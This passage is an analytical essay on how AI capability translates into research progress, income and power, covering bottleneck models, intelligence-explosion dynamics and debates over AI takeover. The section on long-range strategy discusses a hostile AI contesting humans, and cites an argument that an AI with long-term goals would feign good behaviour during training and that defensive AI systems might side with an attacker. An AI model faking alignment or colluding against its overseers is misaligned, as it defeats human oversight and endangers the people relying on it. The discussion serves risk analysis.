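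It also matters whether power means a level or a rate of growth. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, compares productivity growth of 1.8% a year with growth of 2.6%. Over 150 years, the slower rate multiplies living standards about 15-fold and the faster one nearly 50-fold. A 44% increase in the growth rate, which might seem modest on its own, therefore leaves people more than three times as rich.

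### The insurance example

DragonGod proposed measuring real-world capability in money and gave the example of an insurer selling a policy that pays out $1,000,000 if some event happens. Customers will pay at most $100,000 for it. If the insurer is 90% confident that a customer will never claim, the expected payout is also $100,000, so the insurer expects no profit. Raising that confidence to 99%, then 99.9%, and so on cuts the expected payout to a tenth each time.

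| Accuracy | Expected profit per policy | Gain from the last nine | Steps with a 50% chance of success, at this accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $0 | | 7 |
| 99% | $90,000 | $90,000 | 69 |
| 99.9% | $99,000 | $9,000 | 693 |
| 99.99% | $99,900 | $900 | 6,931 |
| 99.999% | $99,990 | $90 | 69,314 |

DragonGod counts each additional nine of predictive accuracy as an equal step and concludes that the returns diminish sharply. In the last column, which applies the horizon formula to the same accuracies, each additional nine multiplies the length of task the system can finish by ten. An owner whose income grew in proportion to that length would earn ten times as much after each step.

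The insurer's profit also rises by exactly $10,000 for every percentage point of accuracy from 90% to 100%, so returns to task success are constant in this example. They diminish only when accuracy is counted in nines (90%, 99%, 99.9%), because each nine adds a tenth as many percentage points as the one before. The example is good evidence that each further gain in capability, measured on that scale, adds less task success, but not that each further gain in task success adds less money.

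The setup has a flaw, but correcting it doesn't change the result. Better prediction doesn't make customers any safer, so an insurer can't become more confident about all of them at once. Suppose instead that 100 of 1,000 applicants will claim, and that the insurer predicts each applicant's outcome with accuracy $a$ and turns away everyone it expects to claim. Its profit per applicant is $90,000 times $(2a-1)$, or $72,000 at 90% accuracy, $88,200 at 99% and $89,820 at 99.9%. Each additional nine of accuracy still adds a tenth as much profit as the one before, because every percentage point still adds the same $1,800.

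### Jones's model of research

Research progress is often used as a stand-in for power because so much else depends on it. Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, treats research as a large set of tasks. For a cancer drug, these might include finding the mutation responsible, working out the shape of a protein, designing a compound, and testing it in cells, animals and people. Machines do some tasks and people do the rest. A laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible.

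Three quantities determine how much AI helps: the share of tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strongly slow tasks hold back the rest. If $r(j)$ is the output on task $j$, the rate of progress is proportional to

$$\left(\int_0^1 r(j)^{\theta}\,dj\right)^{1/\theta}$$

The bottleneck parameter $\theta$ determines how task outputs are averaged. At $\theta = 1$ the result is the ordinary average, and one very high output can make up for many low ones. At $\theta = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, which low values dominate. If two equally important tasks both start with an output of 1 and one of them becomes infinitely productive, the harmonic mean rises only to 2. As $\theta$ falls towards minus infinity, the average approaches the output of the least productive task.

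In this model, a higher success rate can increase both the share of tasks that machines do and their output on tasks they already had. The share can grow because a laboratory gives a task to a machine only when the machine produces more per dollar than a person does. An agent that gets a job right 60% of the time may not be worth using if someone has to check and redo its work, but at 95% it might be.

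Jones proves that, for small improvements, the elasticity of progress to machine productivity equals the machines' share of research spending. If a laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines and they become 1% more productive, it can do the same work with about a third of a percent less money and spend the savings on going faster. Labor accounts for around two-thirds of research spending in the US and other rich countries. Much of the remaining third goes to buildings and materials, so the share that AI could improve is less than a third.

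Since no share can exceed 100%, a 1% gain in machine productivity never speeds progress by more than 1%. If $\theta$ is negative, the elasticity also falls as the machines improve, because a laboratory then spends less of its budget on the cheap machine tasks and more on human tasks.

### The ceiling on perfect machines

How much could infinitely productive machines achieve? Take a laboratory where people do all the work, the output of each task equals the money spent on it, and $\theta$ is $-1$. If the laboratory spreads a budget $D$ evenly, every task has output $D$, and so does the average. Now let perfect machines do half the tasks for free. The whole budget goes to the other half, so each of those tasks has an output of $2D$. The machine tasks drop out of the integral, because one divided by infinity is zero, and progress becomes

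$$\frac{1}{\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{2D}} = 4D$$

Progress is four times as fast. One doubling comes from twice as much money for each remaining task, and the other from half as many tasks limiting progress. If people keep a share $h$ of the tasks, the same steps give $D/h^2$. With 90% of the tasks automated, $h$ is 0.1 and progress is a hundred times as fast. Jones's general formula gives the same two answers for a laboratory that starts with no machine spending.

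For machines that are merely $\lambda$ times as productive per dollar as people, the speedup is $1/(h + (1-h)/\sqrt{\lambda})^2$:

| Share of tasks automated | 10 times as productive | 100 times | 10,000 times | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 90% | 6.8 | 28 | 84 | 100 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 84 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | no limit |

In each of the first three rows, the speedup levels off as productivity rises. With half the tasks automated, going from 100 times human productivity to perfection raises the speedup only from 3.3 to 4. Down the last column, each halving of the share of tasks left to humans quadruples the speedup, so automating the last few tasks raises it far more than automating the first few.

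When a tenth of the work stays slow, Thorstad's arithmetic gave a limit of ten, while Jones's limit is a hundred. Jones's is higher because it assumes the laboratory can move the money it saves to the slow tasks. That makes sense if more staff would speed those tasks up. But if the remaining task is a drug trial that has to follow patients for two years, extra money won't shorten it, and ten is the better estimate.

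Jones's examples assume a laboratory that already spends a third of its budget on machines. Making those machines perfect, without giving them any new tasks, makes progress 2.25 times as fast. If perfect machines also take over a quarter of the human tasks, progress is 4 times as fast, and if they take over 90%, it is 225 times as fast. For a tenfold speedup, even perfect machines have to take over about half of what human researchers do now.

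The ceilings depend heavily on $\theta$. At $-1/2$, perfect machines doing half the tasks give an eightfold speedup instead of a fourfold one, and machines doing 90% of the tasks give a thousandfold speedup. At zero or above there is no ceiling. Jones relies on earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor that estimated $\theta$ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The estimates were negative in every field, with a median of about $-1$. But they came from differences among the people on research teams, so applying them to machines thousands of times as productive as people is a large extrapolation.

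History offers a rougher check. Jones estimates that inverting the matrix behind one large statistical regression would take an economist a lifetime by hand, while a computer does it in a minute. Economics hasn't sped up by anything like that factor. Likewise, the protein-structure program AlphaFold made one important step in drug design vastly better without making drug discovery as a whole much faster. Both cases point to strong bottlenecks. In both, machines took over a narrow set of tasks, and the model predicts small effects from that kind of automation.

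The long-run effect is lower for two further reasons. The speedups apply to the initial rate of progress, and some of the gain wears off if discoveries get harder as a field advances. An economy also needs progress in many fields at once, so fields that AI barely helps may hold back overall growth even if others advance quickly. But Jones expects enormous gains in fields where nearly all the tasks consist of thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design. The results OpenAI released on 372 mathematics problems fit that expectation.

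### Fixed physical inputs

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, by Kording and Marinescu (2025), a neuroscientist and an economist, makes a similar argument about the whole economy. Production needs a physical input $P$, such as trucks, classrooms and surgeons' hands, and an intelligence input $I$, which covers everything that people or machines can do remotely. Output is

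$$Y = \left(\tau P^{\rho} + (1-\tau) I^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where $\tau$ is the weight on the physical input and $\rho$ measures how easily one input replaces the other. If $\rho$ is negative, the two are complements, and output approaches a ceiling as intelligence grows. If $\rho$ is positive, they are substitutes and there is no ceiling. Here is an illustration with equal weights and the physical input fixed at 1:

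| Intelligence input | Output if complements ($\rho = -1$) | Output if substitutes ($\rho = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 266 |

In *Intelligence saturation*, Kording illustrates the first case with a baseball player. A better brain helps the player predict the ball's path, but some balls are too fast or too far away for the player's muscles, however intelligent the player is.

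Kording and Marinescu also split the effect of adding AI into how much intelligence the extra AI produces, which scaling laws address, and how much output the extra intelligence produces, which depends on its complementarity with physical inputs. Returns could therefore diminish in either part or both.

Their evidence for saturation is mixed. One reasonable precedent is that computers and communications technology added at most about one percentage point to annual growth at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s, even though the price of computing fell enormously. They also cite a decline in research productivity of 8 to 10% a year, but this could mean that the easier discoveries are running out, which is a separate issue from how much difference smarter researchers would make. Surveys from 2024 found that generative AI saved American workers as a whole about 1.4% of their time, but this is weak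 evidence about systems that can do most of a job.

The ceiling also depends on the physical input staying fixed. A reader of Kording's essay replied that robots may be limited mainly by their software. If so, better AI would also increase the physical input and raise the ceiling. Kording and Marinescu point to the slow fall in the price of industrial robots, from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025. But price is a poor measure of the physical input robots can provide, because an arm that can do only one job becomes much more useful once software lets it do a hundred.

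### Amodei's limiting factors

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made "marginal returns to intelligence" a common phrase in these debates. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, compares intelligence to pilots in an air force, which gains little by hiring more of them once it runs out of planes. He guesses at five things that play the part of the planes:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
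- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose among them.
- **Complexity.** Chaotic systems defeat prediction however clever the forecaster.
- **People.** Laws, habits and governments slow down many things that would work technically.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

However, Amodei argues that intelligence gradually leads to ways around most of these obstacles, and that only the physical laws are absolute. Researchers might invent laboratory methods that replace animal experiments, design a larger particle accelerator, or make clinical trials less bureaucratic.

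In Jones's model, the tasks that machines can't do at any given moment set a ceiling. Finding a way around an obstacle raises that ceiling by moving a task from the human or physical side to the machine side. Jones and Amodei can therefore both be right, and the remaining dispute is over how fast tasks move.

Amodei offers evidence that progress in biology could be fast. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or editing cells, drives more than half of progress in the field, and he thinks more talented researchers could make these discoveries ten times as fast. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Some discoveries also came long after they became possible. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing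 tool.

The delay is the better of the two arguments, because a discovery that was within reach for decades was presumably not held up by an experiment that nobody could run. Repeated success by the same people is weaker evidence, because a famous scientist also attracts money, equipment and good students. To test Amodei's estimate, someone could go through a field's main discoveries and record how long after its last essential ingredient became available each one was made. Long delays would point to a shortage of insight, and short ones to a shortage of data or tools.

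Amodei expects AI to help build better AI but thinks the effect on science will be smaller than people imagine, because other factors will become bottlenecks. A LessWrong commenter on *Machines of Loving Grace* doubts this, because it's hard to see how anyone could be confident that a bottleneck can't be avoided. That's a fair objection, but nobody has shown that these bottlenecks can be avoided quickly enough to matter, either.

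### Contests and thresholds

All these models measure how much gets produced. When power means beating someone, the curve can look completely different. Consider two sides that start with 100 units of resources each and bet one unit per round until one of them has everything. If one side wins each round with probability $p$, its chance of ending up with everything is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{100}}$$

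| Chance of winning a round | Chance of winning everything |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 50.5% | 88% |
| 51% | 98.2% |
| 52% | 99.97% |

The first percentage point of advantage in task success raises a side's chance of winning by 48 percentage points, and the next raises it by less than two. A small gain can therefore largely decide the outcome when the sides are nearly equal, but it adds almost nothing once one side is clearly ahead.

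Starting resources also matter. A side that begins with 10 of the 200 units and wins 51% of rounds has only a 33% chance of taking everything. It would have to win about 60% of rounds to raise that chance to 98%. Real opponents can also stop playing, form alliances or change the rules, so few conflicts are as decisive as this game.

Insurance becomes a contest when a second insurer enters the market. Suppose one company can't tell its 1,000 applicants apart, charges them all $100,000 and breaks even. A rival then learns to predict claims with 99% accuracy and offers a $90,000 policy to the applicants it expects not to claim. It takes 892 customers and makes about $79 million. The first company keeps 108 customers, 99 of whom will claim, and loses about $88 million even though its predictions have not got worse. If the first company then matches the rival's accuracy, competition pushes the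 price down towards cost, and most of the benefit goes to the customers.

Some goals need only one success. An intruder who tries 1,000 independent ways into a computer network, each with a 0.1% chance of working, gets in 63% of the time. Doubling the chance per attempt to 0.2% raises that to 86%. Almost every attempt fails in both cases, so a low score on a test of individual attempts would not show that the network is safe.

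### Does long-range strategy reward superhuman ability?

Stafford notes in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that chess engines have ratings above 3600, while the highest any person has reached is 2882. If the human and engine rating scales are comparable, a person rated 2882 can expect to score less than 2% of the points against such an engine. Some scenarios in which AI takes control of the world assume that greater skill gives a similar advantage in strategy generally.

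In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that task success doesn't translate into real-world power. They distinguish short-term work, such as an engineer's bridge design, which others can judge when it is done, from long-term strategy, such as a chief executive's plan for the next decade, whose value becomes clear only after years. They accept that AI may far surpass people at processing information, but they expect this to help much less with long-term strategy than with short-term work. The further ahead anyone plans, the more chance and other people's decisions affect the result, until a brilliant forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. So they expect an AI engineer to be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

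Under this argument, a hostile AI with long-term plans would also face people who by then had excellent short-term AI to write their software, secure their networks and analyze their options. If the hostile system's only advantage were long-range strategy, and greater ability improved strategy only a little, the contest would be close to even.

As evidence, Barak and Edelman use the cognitive tests that Swedish men took on entering the army:

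| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, in thousands of kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |

Doctors score higher than even the heads of large companies, who earn three times as much. Barak and Edelman reason that if leadership depended mainly on processing information, leaders would come from the top 0.1%. But chief executives' scores rise with company size and pay, as we would expect if the skill helped. Companies also choose their heads for charm, drive, contacts and experience, and the more traits they select for, the less extreme the average head will be on any one of them. Edelman later agreed that the comparison with chief executives might be the essay's weakest point.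 The comparison also covers only the range of human ability.

Critics also attacked the argument from chaos, arguing that a planner who can't predict the state of the world in ten years can still expect to do better with more money, better technology and more allies, and can work on acquiring them in the meantime. Similarly, a chess player doesn't have to foresee the final position to know that an extra queen will help. The reply was that simple rules capture most of what can be predicted in this way, so a superhuman planner would have little to add. That may be true of deciding to seek resources, but getting them takes a long series of short-term tasks, and Barak and Edelman agree that AI will excel at those.

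The essay's distinction between the two kinds of work is also unclear. One reader pointed to Richard Hamilton's long work on the Poincaré conjecture, whose value was far from obvious until Grigori Perelman completed the proof. Another noted that a takeover needs only one strategy that works, so the essay would have to rule out an advantage in every possible case. The essay's remark that reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games is out of date, since reinforcement learning has produced much of the recent improvement in language models.

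A reply on the Alignment Forum's copy of *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* objects that the essay neglects other routes to disaster, without disputing its claim about strategy. The reply argues that a system with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to behave well during training, to keep training from changing that goal. If the AI systems that people relied on for defense had such goals, they might side with the attacker. People would then lose their assistants and gain an enemy, and a contest that looked even would become lopsided even if no one involved were a superhuman strategist.

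Edelman, writing on LessWrong as benedelman, argued that deterrence and coordination could stop a misaligned AI as long as it wasn't significantly more capable than its human-run adversaries. The betting example suggests that this argument depends heavily on that condition, because with equal resources even an edge of one percentage point per round can be decisive. Barak and Edelman make a good case that superhuman planning would be less of an advantage in politics than in chess, but they haven't shown that the remaining advantage would be too small for an AI to win.

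### What researchers and AI companies have reported

Research offers the best recent evidence on whether success at tasks turns into progress. If machines speed up only some tasks, we would expect work to pile up at the slow ones under Jones's model. A growing backlog wouldn't mean that progress had stalled, because a laboratory can test more hypotheses than before and still fall behind if it generates new ones even faster.

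A case in Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* illustrates the gap between thinking of a hypothesis and testing it. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how certain superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before they had published the answer, Penadés described the problem to an AI agent called Co-Scientist. Two days later it returned five possible explanations, with the team's own at the top. The idea would have saved them years, but Penadés could recognize it as correct only because the team had already done the experiments. A laboratory that hadn't done them would still have had five hypotheses to test. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that once ideas are easy to generate, choosing which ones deserve laboratory time becomes a central problem.

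AI research should have fewer physical bottlenecks, since most of its experiments run on computers. Yet in October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant end-to-end speedup in its own research. According to a Russian news report, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed human work. The share of changes that staff handed over to AI completely rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. People still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training runs went wrong.

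If 11.9% were the share of all research tasks that machines did alone and perfectly, Jones's formula would limit the speedup to a factor of about 1.3. This comparison is very rough, because code changes are only part of research and AI also helps with changes that people finish. Still, it suggests why a company could let AI write most of its code without doing research much faster.

The finding is also weaker than it sounds. It drew on a survey of 12 senior staff and an internal index of 92 tests. The index rose about 30% faster after April 1 than before (0.118 points a month, up from 0.091). The difference wasn't statistically significant, so it could be chance, but the data also don't rule out a real acceleration of that size. Google DeepMind's newest model at the time, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to greater investment and computing power.

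In late November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed the faster pace of recent releases to advances in AI systems that help develop their successors, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). His statement doesn't have to conflict with the earlier one, because the company had released newer models in between. But the Hong Kong site unwire.hk notes in *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* that he gave no figure for the size of the effect. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Google's parent company had also raised its 2026 spending plan from $190 billion to about $205 billion. The October report deserves more weight for the period it covers because it contains measurements.

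We can't infer from this evidence how much far stronger systems would achieve. With $\theta$ at $-1$, perfect machines speed up research by a factor of at most 1.2 when they do 10% of the tasks and 1.6 when they do 20%, but 100 when they do 90%. We would therefore see a small effect today whether automation is about to stall at 20% or continue to 90%. The reports also cover systems that people still have to direct and check, so we can't learn from them what would happen if the systems took over the directing and checking too.

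It would be more informative to list, every few months, the tasks that researchers in one field still do themselves. If the list keeps getting shorter, small effects so far don't imply small effects later. If the same few tasks stay on it while AI improves at everything else, those tasks are the bottleneck, and the next question is whether more money, better instruments or a different kind of experiment could speed them up.

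## Combining the three relationships

Suppose we have decent estimates of how capability responds to compute, how task success responds to capability, and how income responds to task success in some field. To predict how ten times the compute would affect income, we have to combine all three, because the combined curve can be straighter than the individual curves, bend more sharply, or bend the opposite way.

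### Multiplying along the chain

The simplest case is a chain of power laws, whose elasticities multiply. With $C$ for compute, $K$ for capability, $S$ for task success and $P$ for power,

$$\frac{d\ln P}{d\ln C} = \frac{d\ln K}{d\ln C}\times\frac{d\ln S}{d\ln K}\times\frac{d\ln P}{d\ln S}$$

In the 2020 scaling law, accuracy (one divided by the loss) has an elasticity of 0.05 to compute, so ten times the compute raises it by 12%. Suppose, for illustration, that the length of task an agent can finish grows with the 20th power of accuracy, and that income grows with task length to the power 0.8. The 12% rise in accuracy then multiplies task length by 10 and income by 6.3. The elasticity of income to compute is 0.05 × 20 × 0.8, or 0.8, so returns to compute diminish only mildly. If the elasticity of income to task length were 1.2 instead, ten times the compute would multiply income by 16, with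 the same 12% rise in accuracy.

As with the chess odds, the result is the same on any scale for capability, as long as both links use the same one. If a curve isn't a power law, its elasticity changes from point to point. The rule still holds at each point, but a product calculated for today's systems may be badly wrong for systems with a thousand times the compute.

A strong link can make up for a weak one, but it usually can't make up for a ceiling. DragonGod's insurer can't predict more than 100% of claims correctly, so no amount of compute can raise its profit above $100,000 a policy. In general, the outcome is capped at what the later links deliver when the earlier link is at its ceiling. If accuracy per step could never pass 99.9%, an agent's 50% horizon could never pass 693 steps. A ceiling of 100% would put no limit on the horizon. The cap applies only if there is no other route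 to the outcome.

### The faster-than-exponential test

Many arguments about limits start from the premise that capability is a logarithm of compute. Let $x = \ln C$ be capability and $P = f(x)$ the outcome. One more unit of compute raises capability by about $1/C$, so it adds

$$\frac{dP}{dC} = \frac{f'(x)}{C} = f'(x)\,e^{-x}$$

Returns to compute increase exactly when this quantity rises, which requires $f'(x)$ to grow faster than $e^x$, and they diminish when $f'(x)$ grows more slowly. If the outcome is $e^x$ itself, the exponential cancels the logarithm, so the outcome is proportional to compute.

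The word "exponential" can mislead here, because the rate matters. An outcome of $e^{x/2}$ is also exponential in capability, but it equals the square root of compute, so returns diminish. An outcome of $e^{2x}$ equals compute squared, so returns increase. It is easier to apply the test in tenfold steps: the outcome has to grow more than tenfold for each gain in capability that takes ten times the compute. On the chess average, that gain is 242 rating points, and the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow only fourfold, so they fail the test. (An outcome that is truly "super-exponential" in capability, as Altman says of economic value, passes eventually whatever the rate.)

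Here are three possible outcomes for the same logarithmic capability:

| Compute | Capability, $\ln C$ | Exponential, $e^{x/2}$ | Logistic, slope 1 | Another logarithm, $\ln(1+x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3% | 0 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 24% | 1.19 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 10 | 76% | 1.72 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 32 | 97% | 2.07 |

The exponential column follows a power law with an exponent of one half. With an exponent of 1.5, its values would be 1, 32, 1,000 and 32,000.

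The logistic column is an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. The step from 10 to 100 adds 52 percentage points, compared with 21 for the step before, but it takes ten times as many extra units of compute, so each unit adds less. By the test, a logistic curve with slope $k$ has increasing returns to compute only while the success rate is below $(k-1)/(2k)$. With a slope of 1, returns never increase, and with a slope of 2, they increase up to a success rate of 25%. On a chart with a logarithmic compute axis, both curves keep getting steeper up to 50%.

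The values in the last column have no upper limit, but this matters little in practice. Reaching 3 would take about 200 million times the original compute, and reaching 4 would take about $2\times10^{23}$ times.

### Slope and level

All of this concerns slope, or how much more the next unit of compute adds. Whether a system could defeat the people opposing it depends on its level. Say that, on some scale of strategic ability, the human defenders stand at 60, and consider two curves that halve the distance to their ceilings with each tenfold increase in compute:

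| Compute | Ceiling of 50 | Ceiling of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 25 | 100 |
| 100 | 37.5 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 43.75 | 175 |

Returns diminish at exactly the same rate in both columns, and on charts without numbers the curves would look identical. But a system on the first curve never reaches the defenders' level, while one on the second passes it with the first tenfold increase. Flattening is reassuring only if it happens below the level that matters. (That level can rise, too, if the defenders use AI themselves.)

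When a curve has no ceiling, diminishing returns delay reaching a threshold but don't prevent it, and the slope determines how long it takes. At 242 rating points per tenfold increase in compute, gaining 1,000 points takes about 14,000 times as much compute. *From AGI to ASI* conservatively estimates that effective compute grows tenfold a year, so the gain would take about four years. If effective compute only doubled each year, it would take nearly 14 years.

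Thresholds also matter for money spent on a single answer. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, a LessWrong post, suggests that logarithmic returns to longer reasoning probably limit widespread use, but may not matter much if a $100,000 query can solve an open research problem that a $100 query can't. The post leaves open which of these is true. Such thresholds seem likely in mathematics, since a proof with a gap is worth far less than a complete one.

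### More copies and faster thinking

The discussion so far has considered only how compute makes a single system more capable, but compute can also run more copies of the system or run each copy faster. *From AGI to ASI* describes a scenario with millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's. It says it would be hard to argue that this falls short of superintelligence, even though no single copy would be smarter than a person. If that's right, the systems together could reach a dangerous level even if more compute stopped making each one more capable.

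Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* works out what the extra route does to returns. Let $T$ be the compute for training a model and $I$ the compute for running it. The argument assumes that twice as many copies produce twice the output, and that a developer can trade one kind of compute for the other: dividing training compute by $y$ leaves output unchanged if running compute rises by a factor of $y^c$. Trading away all the training compute in this way turns $T$ and $I$ into 1 and $I\,T^c$, and output is proportional to running compute, so

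$$\text{output} \propto I\,T^{c}$$

A developer with twice the chips can double both $T$ and $I$, so the elasticity of output to total compute is $1 + c$. The elasticities add because compute raises output through two routes whose effects multiply each other, whereas they would multiply along a single chain. Epoch AI puts $c$ at around 1, with substantial uncertainty, so doubling all the compute would roughly quadruple output. Even at $c = 0.05$, the elasticity would be 1.05, which still means increasing returns. Running more copies accounts for 1 of that 1.05, so the conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that twice as many copies do twice as much.

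The assumption is reasonable for separate jobs, such as answering different customers (if the price of the work doesn't fall), but not for a single hard problem. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 long tasks, including speeding up code for graphics chips and formalizing a mathematical proof, and kept the best result each time. When the agents worked alone, 50 of them achieved between 81% and 100% of the improvement that 100 achieved. Choosing the best of many independent attempts is known to bring diminishing returns as the number of attempts grows.

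How the agents were organized made a large difference. Ten teams of ten, whose members shared notes on a forum, scored 27% higher on average than 100 agents working alone. They also beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where the researchers tried one. Collaboration raised the average result, and running several teams still gave the researchers several results to choose from. Giving agents more time helped less. On one task, extending a session from 6 to 12 hours raised the average score from 52.0 to 52.7, while adding a second agent for the original six hours raised it by 5.4 points. Both options used the same amount of agent time, so returns to compute at this stage depend heavily on how the compute is used.

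Research is also limited by how many researchers can usefully work in parallel. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), an economist at Epoch AI, points out that no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to design, install and test improvements in sequence. He proposes that useful research effort equals either the supply of researchers or the number that current methods can coordinate, whichever is smaller. If methods of coordination improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the limit never matters. If they improve more slowly, it can delay or prevent an explosion. Copies of an AI share knowledge more easily than people do, which might raise the limit a great deal once but wouldn't remove it.

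Speed helps where more copies don't, because a faster chip finishes a sequence of calculations sooner, while an extra chip only runs another sequence alongside it. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* notes that if better performance requires more compute per request, a company can run fewer copies at once. A system that needs ten times the compute per answer can run only a tenth as many copies on the same chips. But the number of chips is a poor guide to the number of copies. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

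### When outcomes pay for more compute

An AI company can spend the revenue from the end of the chain on more compute at the beginning, and OpenAI describes its business as such a cycle. A participant in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether revenue can keep up with spending on compute. If an agent's work is worth a fixed human wage per hour, a task twice as long is worth twice as much, so revenue falls behind whenever doubling the task length takes more than twice the compute. The participant finds the fixed wage implausible and asks for evidence on how value changes with capability.

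Diminishing returns needn't stop the cycle quickly. Suppose each new model costs ten times as much as the last and brings in 6.3 times the revenue, an elasticity of 0.8. If the current model earns five times the cost of the next one, the ratio of revenue to the next model's cost falls to 3.2, then 2.0, then 1.3, before dropping below one. By that point the company has paid for four more models out of revenue, and compute has grown 10,000-fold. Ord made a similar point for Forethought, arguing that profits can keep paying for the next training run until power, chips or data run out. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Spending alone doesn't prove that the cycle pays for itself, because investors can cover the gap.

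Better algorithms provide another loop. AI improves the algorithms, which raise effective compute, which improves the AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* starts from the usual model, in which capability $A$ grows at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{r}$$

If $r$ is less than 1, growth is slower than exponential. If $r$ is 1, growth is exponential, and if $r$ is greater than 1, it reaches infinity in a finite time. So feedback is compatible with almost any kind of growth. According to METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), the most uncertain part is how much a more capable model speeds up progress in algorithms. The paper lists several reasons an acceleration might fizzle out but finds none of the evidence overwhelming.

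The equation also leaves out how long each round of the loop takes. In an old example by Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, then in one year because they now run twice as fast, then in six months, and so on, reaching infinite speed after four years. If no round could take less than three months, the first four doublings would take 3.75 years and each later doubling would take three months. Speed would then grow 16-fold a year but never become infinite. Ord thinks such a minimum is likely, since designing and training a model always takes some time, and expects growth to settle into a fast exponential before it levels off.

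The two loops can also reinforce each other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere produces a singularity within six years.

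### Two conditions for an explosion

Models of this loop often treat research effort as a single quantity, so that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), GovAI researcher Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates progress in capability from progress in efficiency. The paper defines capability as the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks, so raising it is like hiring more AI researchers.

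A laboratory with a fixed human staff and a fixed stock of chips shows why neither can replace the other. The bottleneck parameter is $-1$, as in Jones's examples. The table gives research output as a multiple of what the staff would produce alone. The AI labor supply is the work the chips can do, with the human staff counted as 1.

| AI labor supply | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
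| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 55 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 93 | 926 |

Down the 50% column, adding AI labor soon stops raising output, because people still have to do the other half of the tasks. Along the top row, widening the range of AI abilities doesn't raise output either, because the same small supply of AI labor has to cover more tasks. Output grows without limit only if both the supply of AI labor and its range of abilities increase.

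Acceleration can sustain itself without extra chips or staff only if each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles both the AI labor supply and the ceiling set by the tasks only people can do. Tadepalli writes these conditions as two ratios that must both exceed one. The efficiency ratio is the yearly growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research staff, 0.92 over 0.86, or 1.07. The capability ratio is 3.45, so each doubling of research raises that ceiling about 11-fold. The capability ratio comes mainly from the growth of METR's time horizon and from an estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work.

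Both estimates are above one, but they are very uncertain. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, the efficiency condition held in 56% of draws, the capability condition in 85%, and both in 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was weaker than capability in 80% of draws, which is a more robust result. Learning how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning everything else in the model would.

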